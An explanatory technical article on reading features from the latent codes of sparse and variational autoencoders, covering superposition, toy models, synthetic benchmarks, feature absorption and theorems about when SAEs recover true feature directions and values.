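# Reading features from the latent codes of sparse and variational autoencoders

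## What does it mean to read a feature from an autoencoder's latent code?

An autoencoder is a neural network that turns its input into an intermediate code and learns to rebuild the input from that code. Each coordinate of the code is called a latent, and its value for a given input is the latent value. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks work inside, train an autoencoder on the internal states of another network, often a language model. They hope each latent will track one recognisable property of the text.

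For a given input, a network layer's activation vector, written h, is a list of numbers with one entry per neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in h, such as the text being in Arabic script. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to read features from single neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained an autoencoder with 4,096 latents on the 512 neurons of one layer, and one of its latents responded mainly to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens (word fragments) but 81% of the tokens that activated this latent.

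Reading a feature from the code means treating the latent value as a measure of the feature, where zero means the feature is absent and a large number means it is strongly present. Nobody can check such a reading directly in a language model, because nobody has a list of the model's true features and their values. Bricken and colleagues report that toy models with a known ground truth were crucial to their early progress. In this approach, researchers build activation vectors from known features, train an autoencoder on the vectors alone, and compare its latents with the original features.

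### Directions, superposition and interference

The comparison needs an assumption about how features make up h. The usual one is that each feature i has a direction wᵢ in the space of activation vectors, and that h is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the value xᵢ of its feature:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ = Wx

The columns of the matrix W are the directions. A feature may depend on the input text in a complicated way; only the step from features to activation vector is linear.

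A space of m dimensions holds at most m mutually orthogonal directions. A network that represents n > m features must therefore let some directions overlap, and this arrangement is superposition. Its cost is interference. Suppose all directions have length 1 and someone reads feature i by taking the dot product of h with wᵢ. The result is

wᵢ·h = xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ

so every other active feature whose direction overlaps with wᵢ changes the reading. Two facts keep the damage small. The number of almost orthogonal directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension, and most features are sparse, which means that they are zero on most inputs and seldom interfere at the same moment.

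A neuron that responds to several features is weak evidence of superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which two features lie on orthogonal directions at 45° to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are orthogonal.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that superposition can arise in training. They drew each feature independently, as zero with probability S and otherwise as a number spread evenly between 0 and 1. A small network then had to compress the n features into m dimensions and restore them:

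h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and b is a learned vector of biases. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by an importance the experimenters assign to each feature.

With five features and two dimensions, the way the network stored features depended on their sparsity. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two antipodal pairs, in which one direction is the negative of the other. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. In another experiment with twenty features and five dimensions, a version without the ReLU learned only the five most important features, however sparse the data.

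The ReLU can remove interference when only one feature is active, which is the most common non-empty input once S is close to 1. If feature j is active, the output for some other feature i is ReLU((wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ). A negative overlap makes the sum negative, so the ReLU outputs zero and the interference adds no error. A slightly negative bias does the same for a small positive overlap. Errors appear when several features are active together, which sparsity makes rare. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, have since proved upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction loss in models of this kind. The bounds are tight when features are very sparse, and they corroborate some of the 2022 findings.

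### The sparse autoencoder

The toy network reads features with the true directions, and its training compares x′ with the true x. A researcher who studies a finished language model has neither W nor x. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to learn its own directions from examples of h:

z = ReLU(Eh + bₑ), ĥ = Dz + b_d

The encoder (E and bₑ) computes the latent values z. The decoder (D and b_d) turns them into ĥ, the reconstruction of h. Each column dᵢ of D is the decoder direction of one latent, and the columns together form the dictionary. Like the output half of the toy model, the encoder of an SAE maps h to estimated feature values. Shi and colleagues therefore class it among "decoders", which can confuse a reader who moves between papers.

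An SAE usually has many more latents than h has dimensions, and then reconstruction alone is too easy a goal. With 2m latents, one could give each neuron a latent for its positive part and another for its negative part. That code rebuilds h perfectly and merely copies the neurons. Training therefore also forces most latents to zero on any given input. Four mechanisms are common:

- An L1 penalty adds λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …) to the squared reconstruction error. It drives latents to zero and also makes the surviving values too small.
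- TopK keeps the k largest encoder outputs for each input and sets the others to zero.
- BatchTopK makes that selection across a whole batch of inputs, which fixes the average number of non-zero latents but lets it vary from input to input.
- JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold, learned separately for each latent, and otherwise returns zero. Its training penalises L0, the average number of non-zero latents per input.

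If an encoder outputs 0.9, 0.3, 0.05 and −0.2, a plain ReLU leaves three latents active, TopK with k = 1 leaves only the 0.9, and JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.1 leaves the 0.9 and the 0.3. Bricken and colleagues used the L1 penalty and gave every decoder direction a length of 1. Without a rule like this, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving the latent values and doubling the directions. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe TopK with a one-layer encoder as a common choice in recent work.

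An SAE's encoder is deliberately weak, applying only one linear map and a cut-off. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, has stronger procedures. According to results collected by Shi and colleagues, sparse optimisation can recover any x with k non-zero entries from about k log(n/k) dimensions under suitable conditions on W, whereas a single linear map that must work for every such x needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly as k². Neither guarantee covers this encoder. Bricken and colleagues worried that an iterative method might be "too strong" and extract features from h that the language model itself could not access. The worry is reasonable, but the later work that Shi and colleagues cite for the same argument left it to be tested empirically.

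### The variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder (VAE), which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013, limits its code with noise. For each latent the encoder outputs two numbers, a posterior mean μᵢ and a posterior variance σᵢ², which describe a bell curve of possible values for the given h. Training then draws a sample from that curve,

zᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ

where εᵢ is fresh random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and the decoder has to rebuild h from the sample. The loss compares each bell curve with a fixed prior, in the standard version again a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1:

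loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²/(2s²) + Σᵢ ½(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²)

The first part is the reconstruction error, averaged over the noise, and the constant s² sets its weight. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) term. It is zero for a latent with μᵢ = 0 and σᵢ² = 1, and about 0.82 for a latent with mean 1 and variance ¼. Encoding precise information about the input raises the KL term, so training does it only where the reconstruction improves by more. Active latents carry information about h. A latent that stays at the prior for every input is inactive, which means it adds nothing to the KL term and passes only noise to the decoder.

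Researchers reading features from a VAE normally use the posterior mean μᵢ as the latent value instead of sampling. In the linear Gaussian case, μᵢ is a fixed linear function of h. Unlike SAE latents, posterior means can be negative, and the penalty on μᵢ² pulls them towards zero without making them exactly zero on most inputs.

### One notation

Papers use the same letters for different things. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write x for the true features in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, while Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) write x for the activation vector in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) use W for the autoencoder's decoder in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*. The first row of the table gives the notation used from here on, and the other rows translate the papers' notation into it.

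| | True features | Activation vector | True directions | Latent values | Decoder directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | x | h | W, columns wᵢ | z (VAE: μ) | D, columns dᵢ |
| Elhage and colleagues | x | h | W | | |
| Bricken and colleagues | | x | | fᵢ(x) | W_d, columns dᵢ |
| Cui and colleagues | x | x_p | W_p | x_m | W_mᵀ |
| Shi and colleagues | f | h | W | z | D |
| Korznikov and colleagues | aⱼ | x | fⱼ | z | W^dec, columns dⱼ |
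| Gupte and colleagues | | h | | z | W |
| Peng and colleagues | | x | | z | W_dec |

The word "feature" needs the same care. Bricken et al. and Peng et al. use it for what the table lists as a latent, and Peng et al. call the property of the input a "concept". It is important to distinguish "latent" from "feature" because the question being tested is whether a latent corresponds to a feature.

### Right directions, right values, good reconstruction

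A claim that an autoencoder "recovers" features can mean that its decoder directions match the columns of W, that its latent values match x, or only that its reconstruction ĥ is close to h.

The usual score for directions is the cosine of the angle between a true direction and the closest decoder direction, with 1 for a perfect match. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that researchers typically ignore the sign of this cosine. This overstates recovery for antipodal pairs. If w₂ = −w₁, a single decoder direction along w₁ counts as a match for both features, so a dictionary that lacks the second feature still gets a perfect score.

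To assess values, one compares zᵢ with xᵢ over many inputs, or checks only whether the two are non-zero on the same inputs. Cui and colleagues set the strictest standard, requiring z to equal x exactly, apart from the order of the latents and extra latents that stay at zero. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) scores directions and firing patterns separately. It includes as a reference an artificial "oracle" built with the true directions and exact values, which therefore scores 1 on both. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison by David Chanin in which directions and firing patterns came closest to the truth at different values of L0, so tuning an SAE for one makes the other less accurate.

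Reconstruction is the only one of these quantities that a researcher can compute without knowing the true directions and values. A common measure is explained variance, the share of the variation in h that ĥ captures. Because h = Wx, the reconstruction is perfect when the directions and values are both right, but it can also be perfect when they are not.

Reconstruction alone doesn't determine which directions the latents represent. Gupte and colleagues consider a linear autoencoder whose decoder D has orthogonal columns of length 1. Multiplying D by any rotation Q gives a decoder DQ that reconstructs every h exactly as well, because (DQ)(DQ)ᵀ = DDᵀ, but the latent values change from z to Qᵀz. In a plane, a 45° rotation turns the code (1, 0) into (0.71, −0.71), so a feature that could be read from one latent is now spread across two. The rotation loses no information, since every linear formula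 that predicts something from all of z has an equivalent that works on Qᵀz.

Sparsity rules out the rotation in this example, because the rotated code has two non-zero latents instead of one, its L1 penalty is 1.41 instead of 1, and a ReLU would not produce its negative value. But in general, sparsity does not guarantee that an SAE with fairly good reconstruction has learned the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, made about 20 features active per input, and trained SAEs with matching settings of 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a decoder direction with a cosine above 0.8. A TopK SAE on the same data recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK result shows that an SAE can reach a score many researchers would accept as fairly good while recovering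 almost none of the true directions. It does not show that an SAE can reconstruct perfectly with the wrong directions, since a third of the variance was left unexplained. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found a related failure in SAEs whose encoder picks latents one after another to fit the remaining error. These SAEs reconstructed better by exploiting interference between the true directions, without learning those directions.

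Latent values can be wrong even when the decoder directions are correct and the reconstruction is exact. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case of superposition, two features in one dimension with W = [1, −1], so that h = x₁ − x₂. Suppose an SAE has these decoder directions and the latents z₁ = ReLU(h) and z₂ = ReLU(−h). Its reconstruction z₁ − z₂ equals h for every input. If only one feature is active, the latents are also right. But if both features equal 1, h = 0 and both latents are zero. When each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, the latents explain a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 99% at p = 0.01 but only 57% at p = 0.3. The best linear reading of h explains 50% at any p.

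The general reason is that the reconstruction loss can miss errors in the latent code. If D = W and there are no biases, then h − ĥ = W(x − z), and whenever there are more features than dimensions, W maps some non-zero errors x − z to zero. Cui and colleagues make the same point by comparing the loss that an SAE minimises, on h, with the loss we would like it to minimise, on x. Computing the second loss requires the true features, which are available only in an artificial setting.

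### Where the known truth comes from

There are two kinds of artificial setting, and results from one do not necessarily hold in the other. In a trained toy model, such as the one Elhage and colleagues used, the experimenter chooses the distribution of x, but the model learns W by gradient descent. With synthetic data, the experimenter also chooses W, by hand or at random, and computes h = Wx without training a network.

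Training a toy model favours directions with negative overlaps, because the ReLU removes their interference when features are active one at a time. Random directions have positive and negative overlaps equally often. In 100 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 0.1 in size, so 20 active features together disturb a simple dot-product reading by roughly half of a typical feature value. An SAE that succeeds on the orderly geometry of a toy model may therefore fail on random directions, as most SAEs did in the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues. Synthetic data also allow a scale and complexity that are hard to arrange otherwise. The benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies among them. Nobody knows whether toy models or synthetic data more closely resemble a language model,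 because a language model's W can't be inspected.

### Three directions in a plane

One example is small enough to compute by hand and still shows superposition. It has n = 3 non-negative features and m = 2 dimensions, with three directions of length 1 at angles of 120° to one another. Cui and colleagues write it as

```
W  =  [ 0    √3/2   −√3/2 ]
      [ 1   −1/2    −1/2  ]
```

so that w₁ points straight up, and w₂ and w₃ point down to the right and down to the left. The overlaps between the directions are the entries of

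```
WᵀW  =  [  1     −1/2   −1/2 ]
        [ −1/2    1     −1/2 ]
        [ −1/2   −1/2    1   ]
```

The 1s on the diagonal are the squared lengths of the directions. Each −½ is an interference term, so a dot product with w₁ gives x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃.

No other choice of three unit directions in a plane has less total overlap. Shi and colleagues give n(n − m)/m as the lower bound for the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries. The bound is 1.5 here, and six entries of ¼ sum to exactly 1.5. Elhage and colleagues also found triangles of this kind among the geometries that their toy models learned in training, without anyone imposing them.

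## When does a sparse autoencoder learn the true feature directions?

In an early test, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI company Conjecture trained SAEs on synthetic activation vectors. As they explain in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), they didn't know beforehand whether the SAEs would learn the directions that had generated the data.

They drew 512 random feature directions in 256 dimensions. About five features were active on each input, with values between 0 and 1. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The SAE had a ReLU encoder, an L1 penalty and decoder directions of length 1.

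Their score was the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS), which averages the cosine between a true direction and its closest decoder direction over all n features:

MMCS = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(wᵢ, dⱼ)

Even a random dictionary gets an MMCS above 0, because a large one contains something fairly close to every direction. With 512 random decoder directions in 256 dimensions, the score would be about 0.2. MMCS also ignores duplicate latents and latents that match no true direction. It measures whether the dictionary contains the true directions, but a researcher needs more than that to trust a particular latent.

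The SAE recovered the true feature directions over a fairly wide range of settings. L1 coefficients from about 0.03 to 0.3 worked, but with weaker penalties the SAE could reconstruct the data well and still miss the true directions. Dictionaries between one and eight times the true number of features recovered almost all of the features, which is encouraging because nobody knows how many features a language model has.

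Larger dictionaries needed larger L1 coefficients, partly because the researchers divided the L1 term by the number of latents. The same coefficient therefore meant a weaker penalty in a larger dictionary. Sharkey later called this a mistake that had made good settings harder to find.

Conjecture's team also looked for signs of recovery that can be checked without knowing the true directions. One was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. The team expected dictionaries that had learned the true directions to agree and wrong ones to differ, because a dictionary can be wrong in many ways. In a small language model, dictionaries of different sizes often disagreed, and the team couldn't tell whether any of them was right. Even high agreement would not have shown that they were right, because many SAEs will find the same wrong directions if the training objective favours them.

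### How hard was the test?

One objection is that two features per dimension is very little superposition. The team listed this as a possible reason why their language model results differed so much from their synthetic ones. Korznikov and colleagues raised the same objection to several early tests and used 32 features per dimension in their own.

The ratio of features to dimensions is a poor measure of difficulty. For random directions, two other quantities better measure how badly features interfere. The first is the overlap between a typical direction and its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that this overlap grows roughly as √(ln n/m) for n features in m dimensions, so adding features matters much less than removing dimensions. The second is the typical error in a dot-product reading, which doesn't depend on n and is about √(k/m) of a typical feature value when k features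 are active together.

| | Features | Dimensions | Active per input | Overlap with closest neighbour | Typical reading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 512 | 256 | about 5 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

On these measures, the 2022 data were easy mainly because so few features were active at once. SynthSAEBench has ten times as many features per dimension as the 2022 data, but its closest neighbours overlap less. Korznikov and colleagues' data are much harder than both. But their TopK SAE still found nearly every direction when all features were equally common, so a high ratio of features to dimensions does not by itself prevent recovery.

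Unequal frequencies reduced that SAE's recovery of true features far more. In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues varied how often each feature appeared, from about 3 in a million inputs to about 6 in a hundred. The TopK SAE now recovered 43% of the features, and the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7–9%. (A Matryoshka SAE is one whose first few latents must also reconstruct the input without the rest.) All four explained 71% of the variance, so the reconstruction score did not show that the TopK SAE had found about five times as many true directions as the others.

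These percentages weight rare and common features equally. In the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively common features, so the directions the TopK SAE missed hardly ever mattered for reconstruction. This is a decent result for finding out what a network usually represents, but a bad one for finding a rare but important feature, because learning that feature would barely reduce the reconstruction loss.

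### Composed features

An SAE can also miss features that are common and barely interfere with each other. The smallest known case has four features, x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂. Every input has exactly one active x feature and one active y feature, much as every coloured object has one shape and one colour. A toy network like those Elhage and colleagues studied compresses the four features into two dimensions. It stores x₁ and x₂ in opposite directions on one axis, and y₁ and y₂ in opposite directions on the other.

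Researchers trained SAEs on this network's activation vectors over a grid of five learning rates and five L1 coefficients. The SAEs mostly learned composed features, which are directions halfway between an x feature and a y feature. When the values of the two active features were independent, this happened almost everywhere in the grid. A few runs with high learning rates and low L1 coefficients learned single features, but other runs with the same settings learned composed features and reached a lower loss.

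The L1 penalty explains why the autoencoder learns the diagonals. If the active x feature has value a and the active y feature has value b, the latent values for the true directions add up to a + b. For the four diagonals, the latent values are (a + b)/√2 and |a − b|/√2, which add up to √2 times the larger of a and b. If a and b are always equal, the diagonals lower the penalty by 29% and use one active latent instead of two. If a and b are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average penalty is 1 for the true directions and 0.94 for the diagonals. Even this small difference decides the outcome, because a one-layer ReLU encoder can compute either code and both dictionaries reconstruct the input exactly.

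It's debatable whether the SAEs failed here, because an SAE receives only points in a plane, and those points don't show which directions the experimenter called features. When a and b are equal, every point lies on a diagonal, and four diagonal directions are the best description of the data. I think this argument is right when a and b are equal but goes too far when they are independent.

When the values are independent, the points fill a square evenly. Their two coordinates are statistically independent along the true axes but not along the diagonals, so a method that searches for independent components could identify the true axes. An SAE's loss does not reward independence.

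When a feature occurs alone, the true directions give a smaller penalty. A lone x feature with value a has a penalty of a with the true directions and 1.41a with the diagonals. If the values are again evenly spread, the true directions have the lower average penalty when more than about 22% of inputs contain a single feature. In a version of the experiment where 75% did, more SAEs found the true directions, but many still didn't. The average penalty in that version is 0.63 with the true directions and 0.77 with the diagonals, which suggests that training got stuck in a worse solution for the SAEs that missed them.

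### The wrong number of active latents

In the composed-feature example, the SAE can reconstruct every input with the true directions. An SAE whose L0 is lower than the number of active features can't do this, so the reconstruction error itself pushes it towards wrong directions. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) studied this with BatchTopK SAEs, whose L0 the experimenter sets directly.

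Their smallest model has five orthogonal features, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature is correlated with each of the other four, which are otherwise independent. An SAE with L0 = 2 learned all five directions. The researchers then initialized a second SAE at the true directions and trained it with L0 = 1.8, and it moved away from them. When the correlation was positive, the decoder directions for the other four features each acquired a positive component of the first feature's direction. The component was negative when the correlation was negative, and absent when there was no correlation.

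Negative mixing is the more worrying kind because most pairs of concepts in language rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry whose direction includes a bit of "not Harry Potter".

A simple case with two orthogonal features, where the SAE can use only one latent per input, shows why training moves in this direction. Suppose both features have the value 1 when active, and the first decoder direction is tilted by a small angle θ from the first feature towards the second. When only the first feature is active, the tilt adds an error of sin²θ, or roughly θ². When both are active and the SAE uses the first latent, the tilt reduces the error from 1 to 1 − sin 2θ, or roughly 1 − 2θ. For a small angle, 2θ is much larger than θ², so some tilt lowers the average error if the two features ever occur together. If the two cases are equally common,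 the best tilt is about 32°, which reduces the average error from 0.5 to 0.19.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a result of this kind for an SAE without biases. The true dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the loss, so training won't settle there from any starting point. But the argument requires only that features sometimes occur together, so it doesn't explain why negative correlation leads to negative mixing. The decoder bias is a likely reason. It can supply the average amount of a feature whose latent is often off. The other latents then adjust that amount up if their own features make the missing one more likely, or down if they make it less likely.

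The larger model has 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with L0 = 11 learned the true directions. At L0 = 5, every latent was affected, especially those for common features. At L0 = 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct. SAEs that began training with too high an L0 and were gradually lowered to 11 learned the true directions, while SAEs that began too low never fully recovered.

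This is a problem for the usual way of comparing SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and choose the SAE with the lower curve. At L0 = 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true directions and restricted to the same L0 had an error of 4.88, so anyone using this method would have rejected the correct dictionary.

All of this happens without superposition. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allowed the directions in the five-feature model to overlap slightly, they found the same mixing with somewhat more noise. They also put the 50 features into 40 dimensions and tested a diagnostic that needs no ground truth, the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions. If many latents contain pieces of the same features, their directions should become more similar, so the average should be lowest near the right L0. The minimum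 was at the true L0 of 11 in the orthogonal model, and roughly there in 40 dimensions.

In two language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near that point also did best at sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can classify known properties of the text. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use have too few active latents. The two results agree, but neither measures the true L0. In some layers the average is nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using it to rule out values that are clearly too low.

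The diagnostic also can't detect every kind of mixing. In the composed-feature example, the four diagonals have the same pairwise cosines as the four true directions, so both dictionaries get the same score. A correct L0 doesn't guarantee recovery either. The SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues recovered almost none of the true features, even though their target L0 equaled the true L0.

### Feature absorption

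Some features occur only when another does. A golden retriever is always a dog, so the feature "golden retriever" (the child) is active only when "dog" (the parent) is. SAEs tend to handle such pairs by feature absorption, in which the child's latent, when active, also represents the parent feature in place of the parent's own latent.

Suppose the two directions are orthogonal unit vectors and each feature has the value 1 when active. A dog of another breed then gives h = w_dog, and a golden retriever gives h = w_dog + w_ret. If the autoencoder has learned the true directions, it needs two active latents to represent the retriever, with a total L1 penalty of 2.

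An absorbing SAE keeps w_dog as the first decoder direction but uses (w_dog + w_ret)/√2 as the second. It can now reconstruct the retriever with the second latent alone, at a value of 1.41. The first latent has to stay silent on retrievers, and one linear map followed by a ReLU can arrange this:

z_dog = ReLU(w_dog·h − w_ret·h), z_ret = √2 · ReLU(w_ret·h)

The two latents take the values 1 and 0 on other breeds, and 0 and 1.41 on retrievers. The reconstruction is exact for both. The absorbing SAE has one active latent on every dog, while the correct SAE has two on every retriever, and the absorbing SAE's L1 penalty is never higher. This advantage doesn't depend on how common retrievers are. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but absorption still frees a latent that they can use for another feature.

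This makes the latents easy to misread. The "dog" latent has exactly the right decoder direction, and the inputs that activate it are all dogs, but it does not activate on any golden retriever. The error in the dictionary is in the child latent's direction, which has a cosine of only 0.71 with the true one.

Real features probably don't have such a fixed ratio. If the strength of "golden retriever" varied independently of the strength of "dog", a single direction could no longer reconstruct both exactly, so the sparser code would add some reconstruction error. Absorption should therefore be strongest where the child feature's strength rises and falls with the parent's.

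Matryoshka SAEs discourage absorption by summing the reconstruction errors of nested groups of latents, such as the first 128, the first 512 and so on up to the full dictionary. The first 128 latents are too few to include one for every dog breed, so the "dog" latent must also activate on retrievers for that group to reconstruct them without the later latents.

### Scores on larger synthetic data

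SynthSAEBench combines these difficulties in one dataset. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. In each tree, a child can be active only if its parent is, its value scales with the parent's, and no two siblings can be active together. Features throughout the dataset are weakly correlated, and the most common are several hundred times as frequent as the rarest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents on these data, because they expect SAEs for language models to have fewer latents than the model has features.

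They score the dictionary with the mean correlation coefficient, which is similar to MMCS but stricter. It pairs each decoder direction with a different true direction, choosing the pairing with the highest average absolute cosine, so one direction can't count as a match for two features. A second score, F1, treats each latent as a detector for the feature that best matches it. F1 combines the share of the latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects, and it equals 1 when both shares are 100%.

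Matryoshka SAEs had the best results on both scores, although they reconstructed the data poorly. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88. Supervised probes, which are linear classifiers trained on h with the true labels, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The comparison is somewhat unfair because SAEs are trained without labels. But it shows that a linear classifier can detect these features almost perfectly from h, so superposition has not destroyed the information the SAEs need.

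Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck lies in SAE designs and their training, since these data satisfy by construction the assumption that features are linear directions. That seems mostly right, but an SAE with 4,096 latents for 16,384 features can often reduce its reconstruction error by mixing a feature it has no latent for into an existing latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found this in *Sparse but Wrong*, where SAEs with 25 latents for 50 features still mixed features at the best L0. Part of the shortfall therefore arises because mixing features lowers the loss when the dictionary is too small, and better optimisation alone would not remove it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and regard it as the problem to solve.

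The benchmark also doesn't show which type of SAE is best at finding true directions. Matryoshka SAEs did well on it but badly in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, where the features had no hierarchy. TopK SAEs did best in that experiment, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test them. The smallest group in the benchmark's Matryoshka SAEs has 128 latents, the same as the number of trees in the data, which may have helped them. To choose an SAE for a language model, a researcher would need to know how hierarchical the model's features are, which no one knows.

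When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made each feature's values vary more, every type of SAE learned more accurate decoder directions but had a lower F1. Their explanation is that large variation makes a direction stand out but also produces many weak activations that are hard to distinguish from interference.

For language models, where neither score is available, researchers rely on indirect tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses SynthSAEBench to check some of these tests against the truth. One test trains a deliberately biased classifier, for example on data in which all doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents most associated with gender are set to zero. When many latents were set to zero at once, the test's score correlated negatively with the SAE's true quality. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets,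 but even that distinguished poorly between variants of the same type of SAE.

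## If the directions are right, do sparse autoencoder activations equal the feature values?

Even an SAE with perfect decoder directions has to work out from h alone how much of each feature is present. Cui and colleagues analyse this step for a simplified SAE that uses the same matrix in its encoder and decoder:

z = ReLU(Dᵀh), ĥ = Dz

It has no biases and no L1 penalty, and training minimises only the average squared reconstruction error. If D equals W, the code is

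z = ReLU(WᵀWx)

so each latent returns the dot-product reading of its feature, including the interference, with negative results set to zero.

### What the theorems guarantee

The main positive result is for extreme sparsity, where almost every non-empty input has exactly one active feature. Cui and colleagues assume that features are independent and equally common, and that no two directions have a positive overlap. In the limit of extreme sparsity, D = W is optimal and z equals x, because the ReLU removes all interference from the single active feature.

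The theorem requires every overlap between feature directions to be zero or negative. A space of m dimensions holds at most 2m such directions, so the theorem covers at most two features per dimension. The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy model violates this condition. Its neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31, so a lone feature with value 1 also activates two neighbouring latents at 0.31. A negative bias could keep those latents at zero, but this SAE has none. Cui and colleagues note that TopK and JumpReLU encoders can tolerate some positive overlap.

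Whether features are "extremely sparse" depends on how many are active together, not on how rare each one is. In SynthSAEBench, the average feature is active on only 0.2% of inputs, yet about 34 features are active at once. The SAEs that Cui and colleagues trained on a real language model, Pythia-160M, keep 32 latents active per input, far more than one.

Another of their theorems drops the sparsity condition and states that D = W minimises the loss if the directions form opposite pairs or polygons. This is true for opposite pairs, as the earlier example of two features in one dimension showed, but for three directions at 120° it's true only in the sparse limit. For example, the input x = (1, 1, 0) gives the code (0.5, 0.5, 0), which reconstructs only half of h. If some inputs activate two latents, making all the decoder directions slightly longer would reduce the average error, so W cannot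 be the optimum. The proof shows that the reconstruction errors average to zero, but large errors can also average to zero if they point in opposite directions.

Cui and colleagues also state that if the SAE has exactly as many latents as features, W is the only optimum in the sparse limit, apart from the order of the latents. They derive this for two orthogonal features but extend it to every W without a derivation. Four features stored as two opposite pairs in a plane are a counterexample. Decoder directions along the four diagonals, the composed features described earlier, also reconstruct every h exactly. The theorems therefore show that the right directions can give the right values, but they don't show that training will find those directions.

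*On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights, which SAEs in use normally have. In the sparse limit, the main part of the loss vanishes exactly when the SAE reconstructs each feature that occurs alone. This is a condition on ĥ, not z, so the diagonals satisfy it too. The paper also shows how training can get stuck before meeting this condition. If an SAE has two latents and keeps only the larger one, the same latent can be larger for two different features. Its decoder direction then settles on a weighted average of the two features, and the other latent never activates.

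### Two wrong readings

Cui and colleagues give two small examples of what happens when several features are active together. In the first, feature 1 has a dimension to itself, while features 2 and 3 lie in opposite directions along the other dimension:

h = (x₁, x₂ − x₃)

For x = (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2) and the SAE returns (0.5, 0.2, 0). Feature 2 has shrunk to a fifth of its value and feature 3 has disappeared. Feature 1, the weakest of the three, now appears strongest. Cui and colleagues call this feature shrinking. An L1 penalty also makes latent values too small, but here the whole effect comes from interference.

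In this example, the code (0.5, 0.2, 0) and the true feature values both reconstruct h exactly, so no encoder can determine from h alone which values are correct. An encoder could return higher values on the assumption that features 2 and 3 are often active together, but that assumption would come from statistics about other inputs.

The second example uses the three directions at 120°. For x = (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), the activation vector h is about (0.17, 0.3). Its dot product with w₁ is 0.7 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.3. The other two dot products are 0 and −0.3, so the SAE's activations are (0.3, 0, 0). Cui and colleagues call the loss of features 2 and 3 feature vanishing and treat it as a severe form of shrinking. Unlike in the first example, the reconstruction is also wrong, because the SAE outputs (0, 0.3) and misses the horizontal part of h.

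### Lost information and encoder error

The error in the second example has two causes. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same number to all three features leaves h unchanged. Every non-negative code that reconstructs this h exactly therefore has the form

(0.4 + c, 0.2 + c, c), with c ≥ 0

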